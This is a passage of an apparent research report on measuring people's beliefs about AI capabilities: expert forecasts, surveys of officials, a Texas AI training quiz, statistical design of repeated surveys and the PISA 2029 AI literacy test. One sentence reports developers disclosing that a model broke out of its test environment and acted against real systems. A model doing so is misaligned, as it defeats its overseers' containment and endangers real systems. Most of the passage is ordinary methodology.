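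"Expert" also means something different in each study. The 46 biology experts included faculty from leading laboratories, who knew a great deal about experiments but not necessarily much about language models. AI Digest found its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Readers who expect fast progress are probably more likely to fill in such a survey, and expecting fast progress made forecasts for 2025 more accurate. None of these groups is a random sample of people who know about AI, so averaging their errors would not give a reliable figure for experts in general.

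It would be very useful if good short-term forecasters could be trusted about the distant future. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes growing evidence that people with a good forecasting record tend to keep it, and examines this over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. But the questions in that tournament resembled each other. In the 2022 tournament, correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views about catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Noise may partly explain this, since 38 questions give only a rough measure of one person's skill.

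Short-term results may also fail to settle long-term disagreements. Two people who predict the same benchmark scores for next year will be rated equally accurate, even if one believes that high scores mean AI will soon do most jobs and the other believes that they mean very little. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as those who expected it later.

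Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. At least one of those medians must be wrong by more than six years.

The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

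## What do we know about officials' understanding of AI?

We know very little about how well officials understand AI, because hardly anyone has tested them. Researchers and pollsters have surveyed officials about AI at least five times since late 2021, but they did not score any answers as right or wrong in the published results.

Academic researchers ran two of the surveys. One covered local elected officials in the United States. The other covered state legislators, and Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report on it in *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

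The other three involved organisations with an interest in the subject. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Penta Group, which sells research on policymakers to companies, polled federal policymakers and gave the results to Axios, which published them in *AI use surges among policymakers*. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored a survey of public servants that the polling firm Public First ran for the Center for Data Innovation, according to the center's parent think tank, ITIF (2026).

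| Who answered | When | Closest the survey came to measuring knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Local US officials (524, then 504) | Spring 2022 and spring 2023 | Whether they felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI |
| 129 state legislative offices | December 2021 to early 2022 | How much they had heard about AI |
| 111 national security practitioners | April to July 2026 | Which AI concepts they knew, and when they expected human-level AI |
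| 2,060 federal policymakers and staff | February to April 2026 | How often they used AI |
| 3,335 public servants in ten countries | 2026 | How confident they felt using AI |

Many of the local officials said they felt inadequately informed. That is a good reason to offer them help, but it doesn't show how much they knew, because self-ratings barely predict test scores. Officials also have more reason than most people to sound well informed.

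The Google-sponsored survey gives each country scores from 0 to 100. But its "Education" score measures whether public servants have access to training, so a country could score very well even if nobody learned anything. In Penta's survey, six in ten respondents used AI at least once a day, and 27% said it informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That growth is worrying if they overestimate how often chatbots are right, but we can't tell from the survey whether they do.

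### What national security practitioners expect

The 111 practitioners are probably the best-placed officials anyone has surveyed about AI. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, including retired generals and former senior White House staff, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. It is also almost possible to check whether their answers were right.

Their median forecast for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. People already disagree about whether today's models are close to that standard, so they may well disagree in 2032 about whether the forecast was right.

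Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. These forecasts are hard to score because it isn't clear what would count as operating outside human control. Within weeks of the survey's close, several developers disclosed incidents in which a model had broken out of its test environment and acted against real systems. The answer is already yes on a loose reading of the question, but it might still be no in 2036 on a strict one. If the outcome were clear, scoring would separate the respondents sharply. Someone who said 15% would get a Brier score of 0.02 if it didn't happen and 0.72 if it did, while someone who said 75% would get 0.56 and 0.06.

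Reports of these beliefs can also be inaccurate. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But their median estimate was 33%, so at least half thought the chance was no more than one in three. The report's foreword says the national security community has "largely gotten right" its verdict on AI, but nobody checked the answers against anything.

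One part of the survey had right and wrong answers, but it concerned probability, not AI. For each timeline, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The years should never get earlier as the probability rises, but 19 respondents, about one in six, put them out of order, including two who had reversed them. A tester who asks officials for probabilities should therefore expect some errors unrelated to AI.

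Respondents also had a low opinion of their colleagues' understanding. Many said the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress, and one said it overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. They may be right, but the researchers had invited criticism by asking for the most significant gap in the community's understanding, and the respondents' own understanding was untested too.

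A low risk rating doesn't necessarily mean that a respondent underestimates what AI can do. Only 10% of respondents rated AI's automated analysis of threat-related content as a critical cyber risk, the lowest share for any option. Verma found this interesting because models are very good at such analysis. But a practitioner could know that and still consider it less dangerous than AI that finds security holes, which 52% rated as critical.

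### The Texas quiz

A web search for tests of officials' AI knowledge found no study that reported scores, but it did find quizzes that come with training courses. For example, the US Department of Commerce (2026) tests its staff's vocabulary by asking which term refers to AI that creates new content, and prints the answer ("Generative AI") directly below the question.

Texas has gone further than most governments by making AI training compulsory. Under a law in force since September 2025, local government employees and officials must take a course every year if they use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties, according to County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials. A state agency must certify at least five courses a year, according to a bill analysis from the Texas Legislature. The EU's rule on AI literacy, by contrast, places the duty on organisations.

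The Texas Municipal League Intergovernmental Risk Pool, which insures local governments, provides AI training. Its *2025/2026 Artificial Intelligence Training Program* includes a quiz of ten questions with four options each, and the answer key is in the same document.

| What the questions are about | Number | Example of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use, risk and accountability | 6 | Employees may use only AI tools that their employer has authorised |
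| What AI is and how it works | 3 | It identifies patterns in large amounts of data |
| How accurate AI is | 1 | It may produce confident but incorrect information |

Suppose the licensing official worked for a Texas city and got all ten questions right. If she hadn't looked at the answer key, her manager could reasonably conclude that she had seen the main rules. But the manager would learn almost nothing about what she thinks AI can do, because no question names a model or covers how often it succeeds. If she thought her chatbot got one summary in 100 wrong and a colleague thought it got half wrong, both would choose the correct answer to the question about accuracy.

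An official could also score well without knowing much about AI. The correct answer is C for six of the ten questions, so anyone who marks C throughout gets 60%. Many of the wrong options are implausible, such as "AI outputs are always accurate" or the option to enter confidential data when an AI tool starts to cause harm. Social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour, is a wrong answer to the question about appropriate uses and the right answer to a later question about prohibited uses.

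The form has separate lines for an "original" and a "corrected" test score. TMLIRP's *2025/2026 Cybersecurity Awareness Training Assessment of Knowledge (Test)* has the same two lines, so this seems to be the pool's standard procedure. Most likely, employees can fix their mistakes. That is a sensible way to teach, because people leave with the right answers, but an employer that keeps only the corrected score can't tell who knew the material. Someone who marked C for every question, learned which four answers were wrong and guessed again on those would average 7.3 out of 10.

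Even a short quiz can include words whose meaning is contested. The Texas answer key marks "Computers that think and reason like humans" as a wrong description of AI, while the Commerce Department's course teaches that AI has moved from "chatting" to "reasoning" and can "think" through a problem. An employee who had taken the Commerce course might well choose that wrong answer on the Texas quiz, although the course doesn't say "like humans" and so doesn't strictly contradict the key.

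### Why officials are hard to test

Most officials don't reply to surveys about AI. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices took part, or about 2%. The sample resembled the full population in sex, chamber and length of service, with somewhat more Republicans. But legislators who follow AI are probably more likely both to answer a survey about it and to know something about it. If 30% of all legislators could pass a test, and those who could were three times as likely to take it, 56% of the test-takers would pass. Comparing the sample with the population on sex, chamber and length of service would not reveal the error.

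Personal contact improves the response rate. The Institute for Security and Technology recruited through professional networks, offered $150 and got 111 completed surveys from 350 invitations. It still warns that people who consider AI an important issue may be overrepresented.

It is also often unclear whose knowledge a survey measures. Staff could answer the questionnaire for state legislators on behalf of their office, and Penta's 2,060 respondents include senior staff and, according to Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), "key opinion formers". If a legislator follows her adviser's recommendations on AI, the adviser's knowledge may matter more than hers, but a survey that combines their answers doesn't show what either group knows.

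Politicians have another reason to refuse to be tested, because a wrong answer can lose them votes. The National (2026) compares questions about AI to the old question of whether a candidate knows the price of milk, and argues that politicians should now be prepared for them. Legislators who take a test could be badly hurt if a low score leaked, and they have little to gain from doing well.

It is hard to promise anonymity in such small groups. The state survey asked about age, gender, race, political leaning, years in office and type of community. The answer options allow 9,000 combinations, which is more than the number of state legislators, so anyone with an unusual profile would be easy to identify. Small groups also make results imprecise. If 10 of a committee's 30 members took a test and half of them got a question right, the share of the whole committee who would get it right could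 be about 26 percentage points higher or lower, even if the 10 were a random sample.

### Testing the staff

Staff have less to lose from being tested than elected politicians do, and many of them do the work on AI. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation describes congressional staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Several organisations already run courses for such staff, and attendees could take a short anonymous test before the first session. Supervising the test would keep them from asking a chatbot.

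The results would describe only people who sign up for AI courses, who may know more than their colleagues or may have signed up because they know less. Anonymous test-takers also have little reason to try hard, though a small prize for accuracy would help. Even if staff scored well, their bosses might not listen to them. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to link scores to later decisions, which full anonymity prevents.

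### Scoring what officials say in public

Officials often talk about AI in hearings, speeches and reports, so researchers could measure their accuracy without surveying them. The researchers would collect statements about what AI can do, drop those too vague to check, and have two people independently compare the rest with the evidence available when each statement was made.

Officials' understanding of AI is hard to judge from their public statements. In 2019, for example, the Idaho legislature debated a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its sponsor, Representative Chaney, said there was "no way to know how much weight is placed on a given factor", as Jacobson and colleagues report. This factual claim is true only of tools whose developers keep the weights secret, and some developers publish them, so a coder would have to guess which tools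 he meant. Chaney also had a reason to put the point strongly, because his bill was meant to force disclosure.

At first, the bill's supporters also argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the supporters argued only for transparency. A researcher who coded only the later speeches might conclude that the supporters no longer believed the software was biased, when they had probably just found a better way to win votes.

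Officials' statements about AI may not be in their own words either. In Penta's survey, 40% of respondents said they use AI to write or edit statements, memos and reports, so an accurate claim about AI might have come from a chatbot. Transformer reports that briefings by AI companies fill gaps in Congress's expertise, so a claim might also come from a lobbyist. Official documents usually have several authors and reviewers, and show at best what an institution was willing to publish. Officials can also avoid mistakes by saying nothing, and those who speak most about AI would have the most chances to be wrong.

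Penta coded public statements by 161 congressional candidates to place them on a scale from −100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI"). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. These scores measure what candidates want to do about AI, not how accurately they understand it. Two candidates at opposite ends of the scale could both believe that AI will soon do most legal work, but one would welcome it and the other would try to stop it.

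Coding officials' statements would still help find errors that matter. If a committee report says that a model cannot do something it already does, the error may affect the law no matter who wrote it. But a count of such errors would not be a good test of any one politician's understanding.

### Asking for forecasts

Officials could also make forecasts with clear outcomes and short deadlines, as the expert panels do. A wrong forecast is less embarrassing than a failed quiz, because experts get forecasts wrong too.

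Officials' forecasts, like experts', would reflect both their knowledge of current AI and their guesses about progress. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different groups have noticed the same leap in capability. But some respondents may have been repeating forecasts they had read. Asking for their reasons, or asking questions on which no public forecast exists, would help distinguish these explanations.

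Predictions about a current model can be checked within days, while the forecasts of AGI-like systems will take years to check. The national security survey took 30 to 50 minutes. Ten more minutes would have been enough to describe ten office tasks, name a model and ask in how many of 20 attempts it would complete each one. The researchers could have run the model and scored the answers the same week. Ten tasks would be too few to judge any one official, but 111 sets of answers would show whether the group expected too much or too little of that model on those tasks.

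## How could beliefs about AI be tracked as the models change?

A correct belief about AI can become wrong when the models change. If 60% of people say in 2023 that AI cannot do a certain task, and it can't, they are right. If AI can do the task by 2026 and everyone gives the same answer as before, only the other 40% are right.

The correct answers to survey questions about AI can change before most surveys are repeated. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The later model had tools, which may explain part of the rise. The early score was also low by design, because the exam included only questions that leading models had failed, as Peh and colleagues note. Still, anyone who learned in early 2025 that AI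 fails more than nine in ten of these questions, and heard nothing after that, was badly wrong less than two years later.

Test developers' beliefs about AI can also become outdated. In *Shaping Future Success*, a December 2025 article about the OECD's planned test of media and AI literacy, Piacentini (2025) wrote that humans still did better than AI on PISA's mathematics questions. AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad five months earlier, so the comparison was probably based on older models.

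### Did people change, or did the answer key?

This is easiest to work out when people estimate a success rate. The gap between belief and fact is the average estimate minus the measured rate, so

change in the gap = change in estimates − change in the measured rate

Here is an invented example for an office chatbot that gets an upgrade:

| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of its success rate | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
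| Measured success rate | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Gap | −10 points | −25 points | −15 points |

People noticed that the chatbot had improved, but they now underestimate it by more than before. Reporting only the gap between their estimates and its actual performance would make it look as if they had learned nothing.

With right-or-wrong questions, researchers can rescore the old answers with the new key. Suppose that in the opening example the share who think AI can't do the task drops from 60% in 2023 to 50% in 2026. The 2023 answers would score 40% on the 2026 key, and the 2026 answers score 50%, so people have moved 10 points towards the current right answer. If each year were scored only with its own key, accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%, which would look like a loss of understanding.

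Re-scoring works only if the researchers know the right answer at each date. They therefore have to run the models again at every wave (each round of a repeated survey), with the same tasks, tools and limits. They can't reuse the previous wave's answer key, even for a product that has kept its name.

The answer to a dated question, such as how many summaries a named model got right in November 2026, will never change. But by 2029 such a question mostly tests whether people remember an old product. The company may also have withdrawn the model by then, so nobody could try it on new tasks. Including at least one model with downloadable weights would help, since researchers can keep a copy.

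Each wave of a survey can repeat the same core questions about settled facts, such as whether chatbots can make things up. If scores on these questions rise, people have learned those facts. They may still have lost track of what the newest models can do, so the core questions need to be scored separately.

Peh and colleagues face a similar problem in tests where candidates use an AI. They treat a new model as a new test form, which means retesting every question, retiring those that no longer work, and linking the versions through anchor items (questions that appear in both).

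A survey about what AI can do could link an old version to a new one by using both in the same year. For example, in 2026 everyone would answer form A, about that year's models. In 2027 a random half of the sample would answer form A again, and the other half would answer form B, about the new models.

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 sample | 62% right | not yet written |
| 2027 sample | 64% right | 55% right |

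People did 2 points better on the same questions, so the 7-point drop from 62% to 55% does not show that understanding fell. Because the forms were assigned at random in 2027, the 9-point difference between the halves comes from the questions, apart from sampling error. Either the new models were harder to judge or the new questions were worse. Trying form B on a few dozen people and asking them to explain their answers would help show which.

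### New people or the same people?

Most opinion polls use a new sample each time, so the sample reflects the current population and nobody has seen the questions before. But this method reveals only the net change. If 12% of people drop a false belief and 8% acquire it, the poll shows only a 4-point improvement.

A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show changes in individual beliefs as well as in the average. The expert panel LEAP, for example, asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average answer rose by only 0.20 on a scale where electricity counts as 8, but 15% of participants raised their answers by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

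Taking part in a panel can change what its members know. Someone asked to estimate a chatbot's success rate in March may look it up before September, and then know more than the people the panel represents. Members also drop out, which can distort the results. Suppose half of a panel's members are interested in AI, and 70% of them know a certain fact, compared with 50% of the rest, so that 60% know it overall. If 80% of the interested members return but only 40% of the others do, the share rises to 63% even if nobody has learned anything. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answers removes this second error, but the result then describes only the people who stayed.

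Mixing the two designs reveals both problems. If half the people in each wave are new, a gap between new and returning members shows how much taking part in earlier waves has changed the returning members, or how unusual the people who stay are.

### How large must a change be?

With a random sample of n people, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). A change between two separate samples contains the error of both, so its standard error is

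√(2p(1 − p)/n)

If about 50% of people hold a belief and each wave surveys a separate sample of 1,000 people, the standard error of the change between two waves is about 2.2 percentage points. The smallest change that can be distinguished from no change with 95% confidence is 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points.

The survey is somewhat less sensitive than this threshold suggests. If the true change is exactly 4.4 points, random error will push the observed change below the threshold half the time. A true change must be about 6.3 points for the survey to detect it four times in five.

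In a panel, the error is multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between people's answers in the two waves. The last column of the table assumes r = 0.6.

| People per wave | Smallest significant change, new samples | True change detected four times in five, new samples | Smallest significant change, same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 points | 8.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
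| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |

The 4-point improvement in the earlier example would therefore be indistinguishable from sampling error in two separate samples of 1,000, but a panel of 1,000 would detect it.

Real surveys usually do worse than this. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents use AI every day, the share of daily users who hold a belief has to move by 9.8 points for the change to be detected. For a group the size of the 111 national security practitioners, it has to move by 13 points. Weighting also reduces precision. And a survey that checks 20 questions at this significance level will produce about one false alarm per wave on average, even if nothing has changed.

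Asking people for numerical estimates makes changes in small groups easier to detect. If people's estimates of a success rate have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 111 estimates has to move by only 6.6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, half as much as the share of people giving a particular answer would.

AI agents that fill in surveys could cause an error that grows between waves, and larger samples would not protect against it. If people get 50% of the questions right and agents get 95%, a rise in the share of agents from zero to 10% lifts the average score from 50% to 54.5%. With 1,000 respondents, that increase is enough to look like a real improvement. Rilla and colleagues paid their human participants £0.75 for a survey that one of their agents completed for about $0.04, so people have a financial incentive to use agents. The researchers recommend stronger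 identity checks and closer analysis of open-text answers.

### Do the questions still mean the same thing?

Researchers can measure a change precisely and still misread it if people have started to interpret the question differently. A question has measurement invariance if people who understand AI equally well are equally likely to answer it correctly, regardless of their language, their group or the year they are asked.

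In the factor model from earlier, we can write a person's answer to question j as

x_j = τ_j + λ_j F + e_j

The new term τ_j is the question's starting level, the average answer of people whose level on the factor F is zero. To compare averages between years, both the loading λ_j and the starting level τ_j must stay the same. For example, a question might use the word "agent" for an AI that carries out tasks by itself. As the word spreads, more people will understand the question and get it right even if they know no more about what agents can do, so τ_j will rise without any change in F.

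What people mean by "AI" can change in the same way. If more people think first of chatbots when they hear the word than did in Pew's 2026 survey, answers to "Does AI make things up?" may change too.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Peh and colleagues describe for comparing groups of test-takers, can also help researchers look for such drift between years. They match people from different years on their total scores and compare how they did on a single question. For example, among people who get 12 of 20 questions right, 60 of 100 might answer the "agent" question correctly in 2026 and 80 of 100 in 2029. The odds of a correct answer would be 60/40 = 1.5 in 2026 and 80/20 = 4 in 2029, so the ratio of 2026 to 2029 would be 0.375. The procedure pools such ratios over all total scores, and testers often multiply the natural logarithm of the result by −2.35. A pooled ratio of 0.375 would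 give +2.3. By a common rule of thumb, anything beyond 1.5 in either direction is a large difference, so the question should not count towards the trend.

Researchers have to update the answer key first. Otherwise, a question whose correct answer has changed will look like one whose meaning has changed. As with comparisons between countries, the procedure can't detect a shift that affects every question equally.

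Few of the AI literacy scales in Lintner's review have passed even the simpler checks between groups, and the scales are so new that researchers have had little time to check them across years.

PISA puts more work into keeping its questions comparable across years and languages than most studies can. OECD's *First Draft PISA 2029 Technical Standards* (2026) require countries to reuse old questions unchanged unless the source version has been revised, the question contains an outright error or the national context has changed. National centres must translate the tests without machine translation or generative AI, and new questions are translated twice and the two versions reconciled into one. But the simulated online environment in the AI literacy tasks is exempt from double translation, so awkward wording there could make a task harder in one language than in another.

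### PISA 2029 and other plans

ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run PISA 2029 for the OECD, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. Participating 15-year-olds will take a test of media and AI literacy (MAIL) as well as the usual tests of reading, mathematics and science.

*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of the test's framework, divides MAIL into five competences: accessing and using digital tools, analysing and evaluating content, creating content, taking part and collaborating, and acting ethically. Some tasks are short, with multiple-choice or brief written answers. In longer ones, students work in a simulated online environment. In the draft's example, they receive instructions in a chat tool, read a news page and search other websites before they respond.

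Little of this concerns how often AI succeeds, although the draft says learning tasks should have students recognise AI's capabilities and limitations. The task "To Use AI or Not?" comes close, because students say in which situations they would use a chatbot. But a student might say no for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, such as a school ban or wanting the practice. In "Flag the AI", students decide whether AI made an image and explain why. The correct answer for a particular image stays the same, but the reasons can become outdated as image generators change. A student could still earn a mark in 2029 for writing "The hands look wrong", even if new generators draw hands perfectly.

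Piacentini says MAIL leaves out deeper thinking about training data and design decisions because a large-scale test can't easily capture it. Testing time is also limited. The slides in *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment* list an hour for the test and six minutes for a questionnaire, and the draft technical standards place MAIL within a two-hour test shared with the other three subjects.

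The MAIL field trial will take place in 2028 and the main survey in 2029, according to The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* notes that the draft descriptions of student progress will change after the pilot and field trial, so nobody has validated the test yet. The OECD released the main findings of PISA 2025 in September 2026 and will publish those for its extra subject, learning in the digital world, in May 2027 (OECD, 2026). On the same schedule, the MAIL results would appear in May 2031, about two years after the students took the test. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74% in about the same length of time.

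MAIL may also never produce trend data. ACER says that PISA assesses a different "innovative domain" in every cycle, so the OECD would have to make an exception to repeat MAIL.

ICILS, a repeated study of digital skills among 13- and 14-year-olds, is a better prospect for measuring a trend. According to IEA (2025), the association that runs it, each cycle keeps a core of evaluation and reasoning skills and adds new focus areas, which will include AI in 2028. IEA also reports that the AI tasks will be in the computational thinking part, which was optional in 2023 but all participating countries will take in 2028.

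The OECD and European Commission's *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2026) is a new framework for schools. It sets out for teachers what pupils should learn, and MAIL draws on it, but it isn't a test. The draft covered engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The framework reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft before the final version came out in June.

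Repeated national polls already track beliefs about AI, but most don't compare those beliefs with what AI can do. Gallup, for example, recorded a shift in Americans' views of AI's driving, but without a measure of how well AI drove in each year, we can't tell whether those views became more or less accurate.

### A small tracker

A research group could track beliefs about capabilities better with a short survey. Every respondent would answer six questions about settled facts and, for each of 12 office tasks, estimate how many of 20 attempts a named model would complete. The researchers would run the model on those tasks in the same week.

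| | Users | Officials' staff | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per wave | 2,000, half of them returning | 150, the same people if possible | 150, the same people |
| Frequency | Twice a year | Once a year | Twice a year |
| Extra questions | Which AI they use, and one open-text question | Four tasks from their own work | Forecasts of the next wave's results |

The licensing official from earlier would fit in the middle column. Her answers would need a code that links them from year to year without revealing her name, and her department should see only group results.

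The researchers would replace four of the 12 tasks in each wave. They should choose the four at random to avoid dropping only the tasks the model has mastered. They could keep the tasks secret while in use, so that models aren't trained on them, and publish each task once it is replaced so that others can check the answer key.

Extra money should go to running the model more often before it goes to surveying more people, because the survey can already detect smaller changes. With 50 runs of each task, or 600 in total, the measured success rate would have to change by up to 5.7 points before the researchers could be sure that the model itself had changed. With 300 runs per task, that threshold drops to 2.3 points. The users' average estimate would need to move by only about 1.6 points, even if all 2,000 people were new and their estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points.

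Some parts of this design have a record, while others exist only on paper.

| Part of the tracker | What researchers have already done | What nobody has validated for this use |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates scored against a model's results | Several experiments with hundreds of people | Whether a person's accuracy is stable between waves |
| Repeated and overlapping questions | Standard practice in tests such as PISA | Whether they can link beliefs about successive AI models |
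| Checks for changes in meaning | Hornberger and colleagues found two faulty questions across three countries | The same check across years |
| A panel of experts | LEAP has run since 2025 | The link between their forecasts and their beliefs about current models |
| A panel of officials' staff | Surveys of attitudes and self-reported use | Recruitment, honest effort and scoring |

A pilot could fill the first gap cheaply. Three hundred people would estimate one model's success on 24 tasks, then estimate the same model's success on 24 similar tasks six months later. If the people who were accurate in the first round were no better than the others in the second, the tracker could still follow group averages, but individual scores would not be useful.
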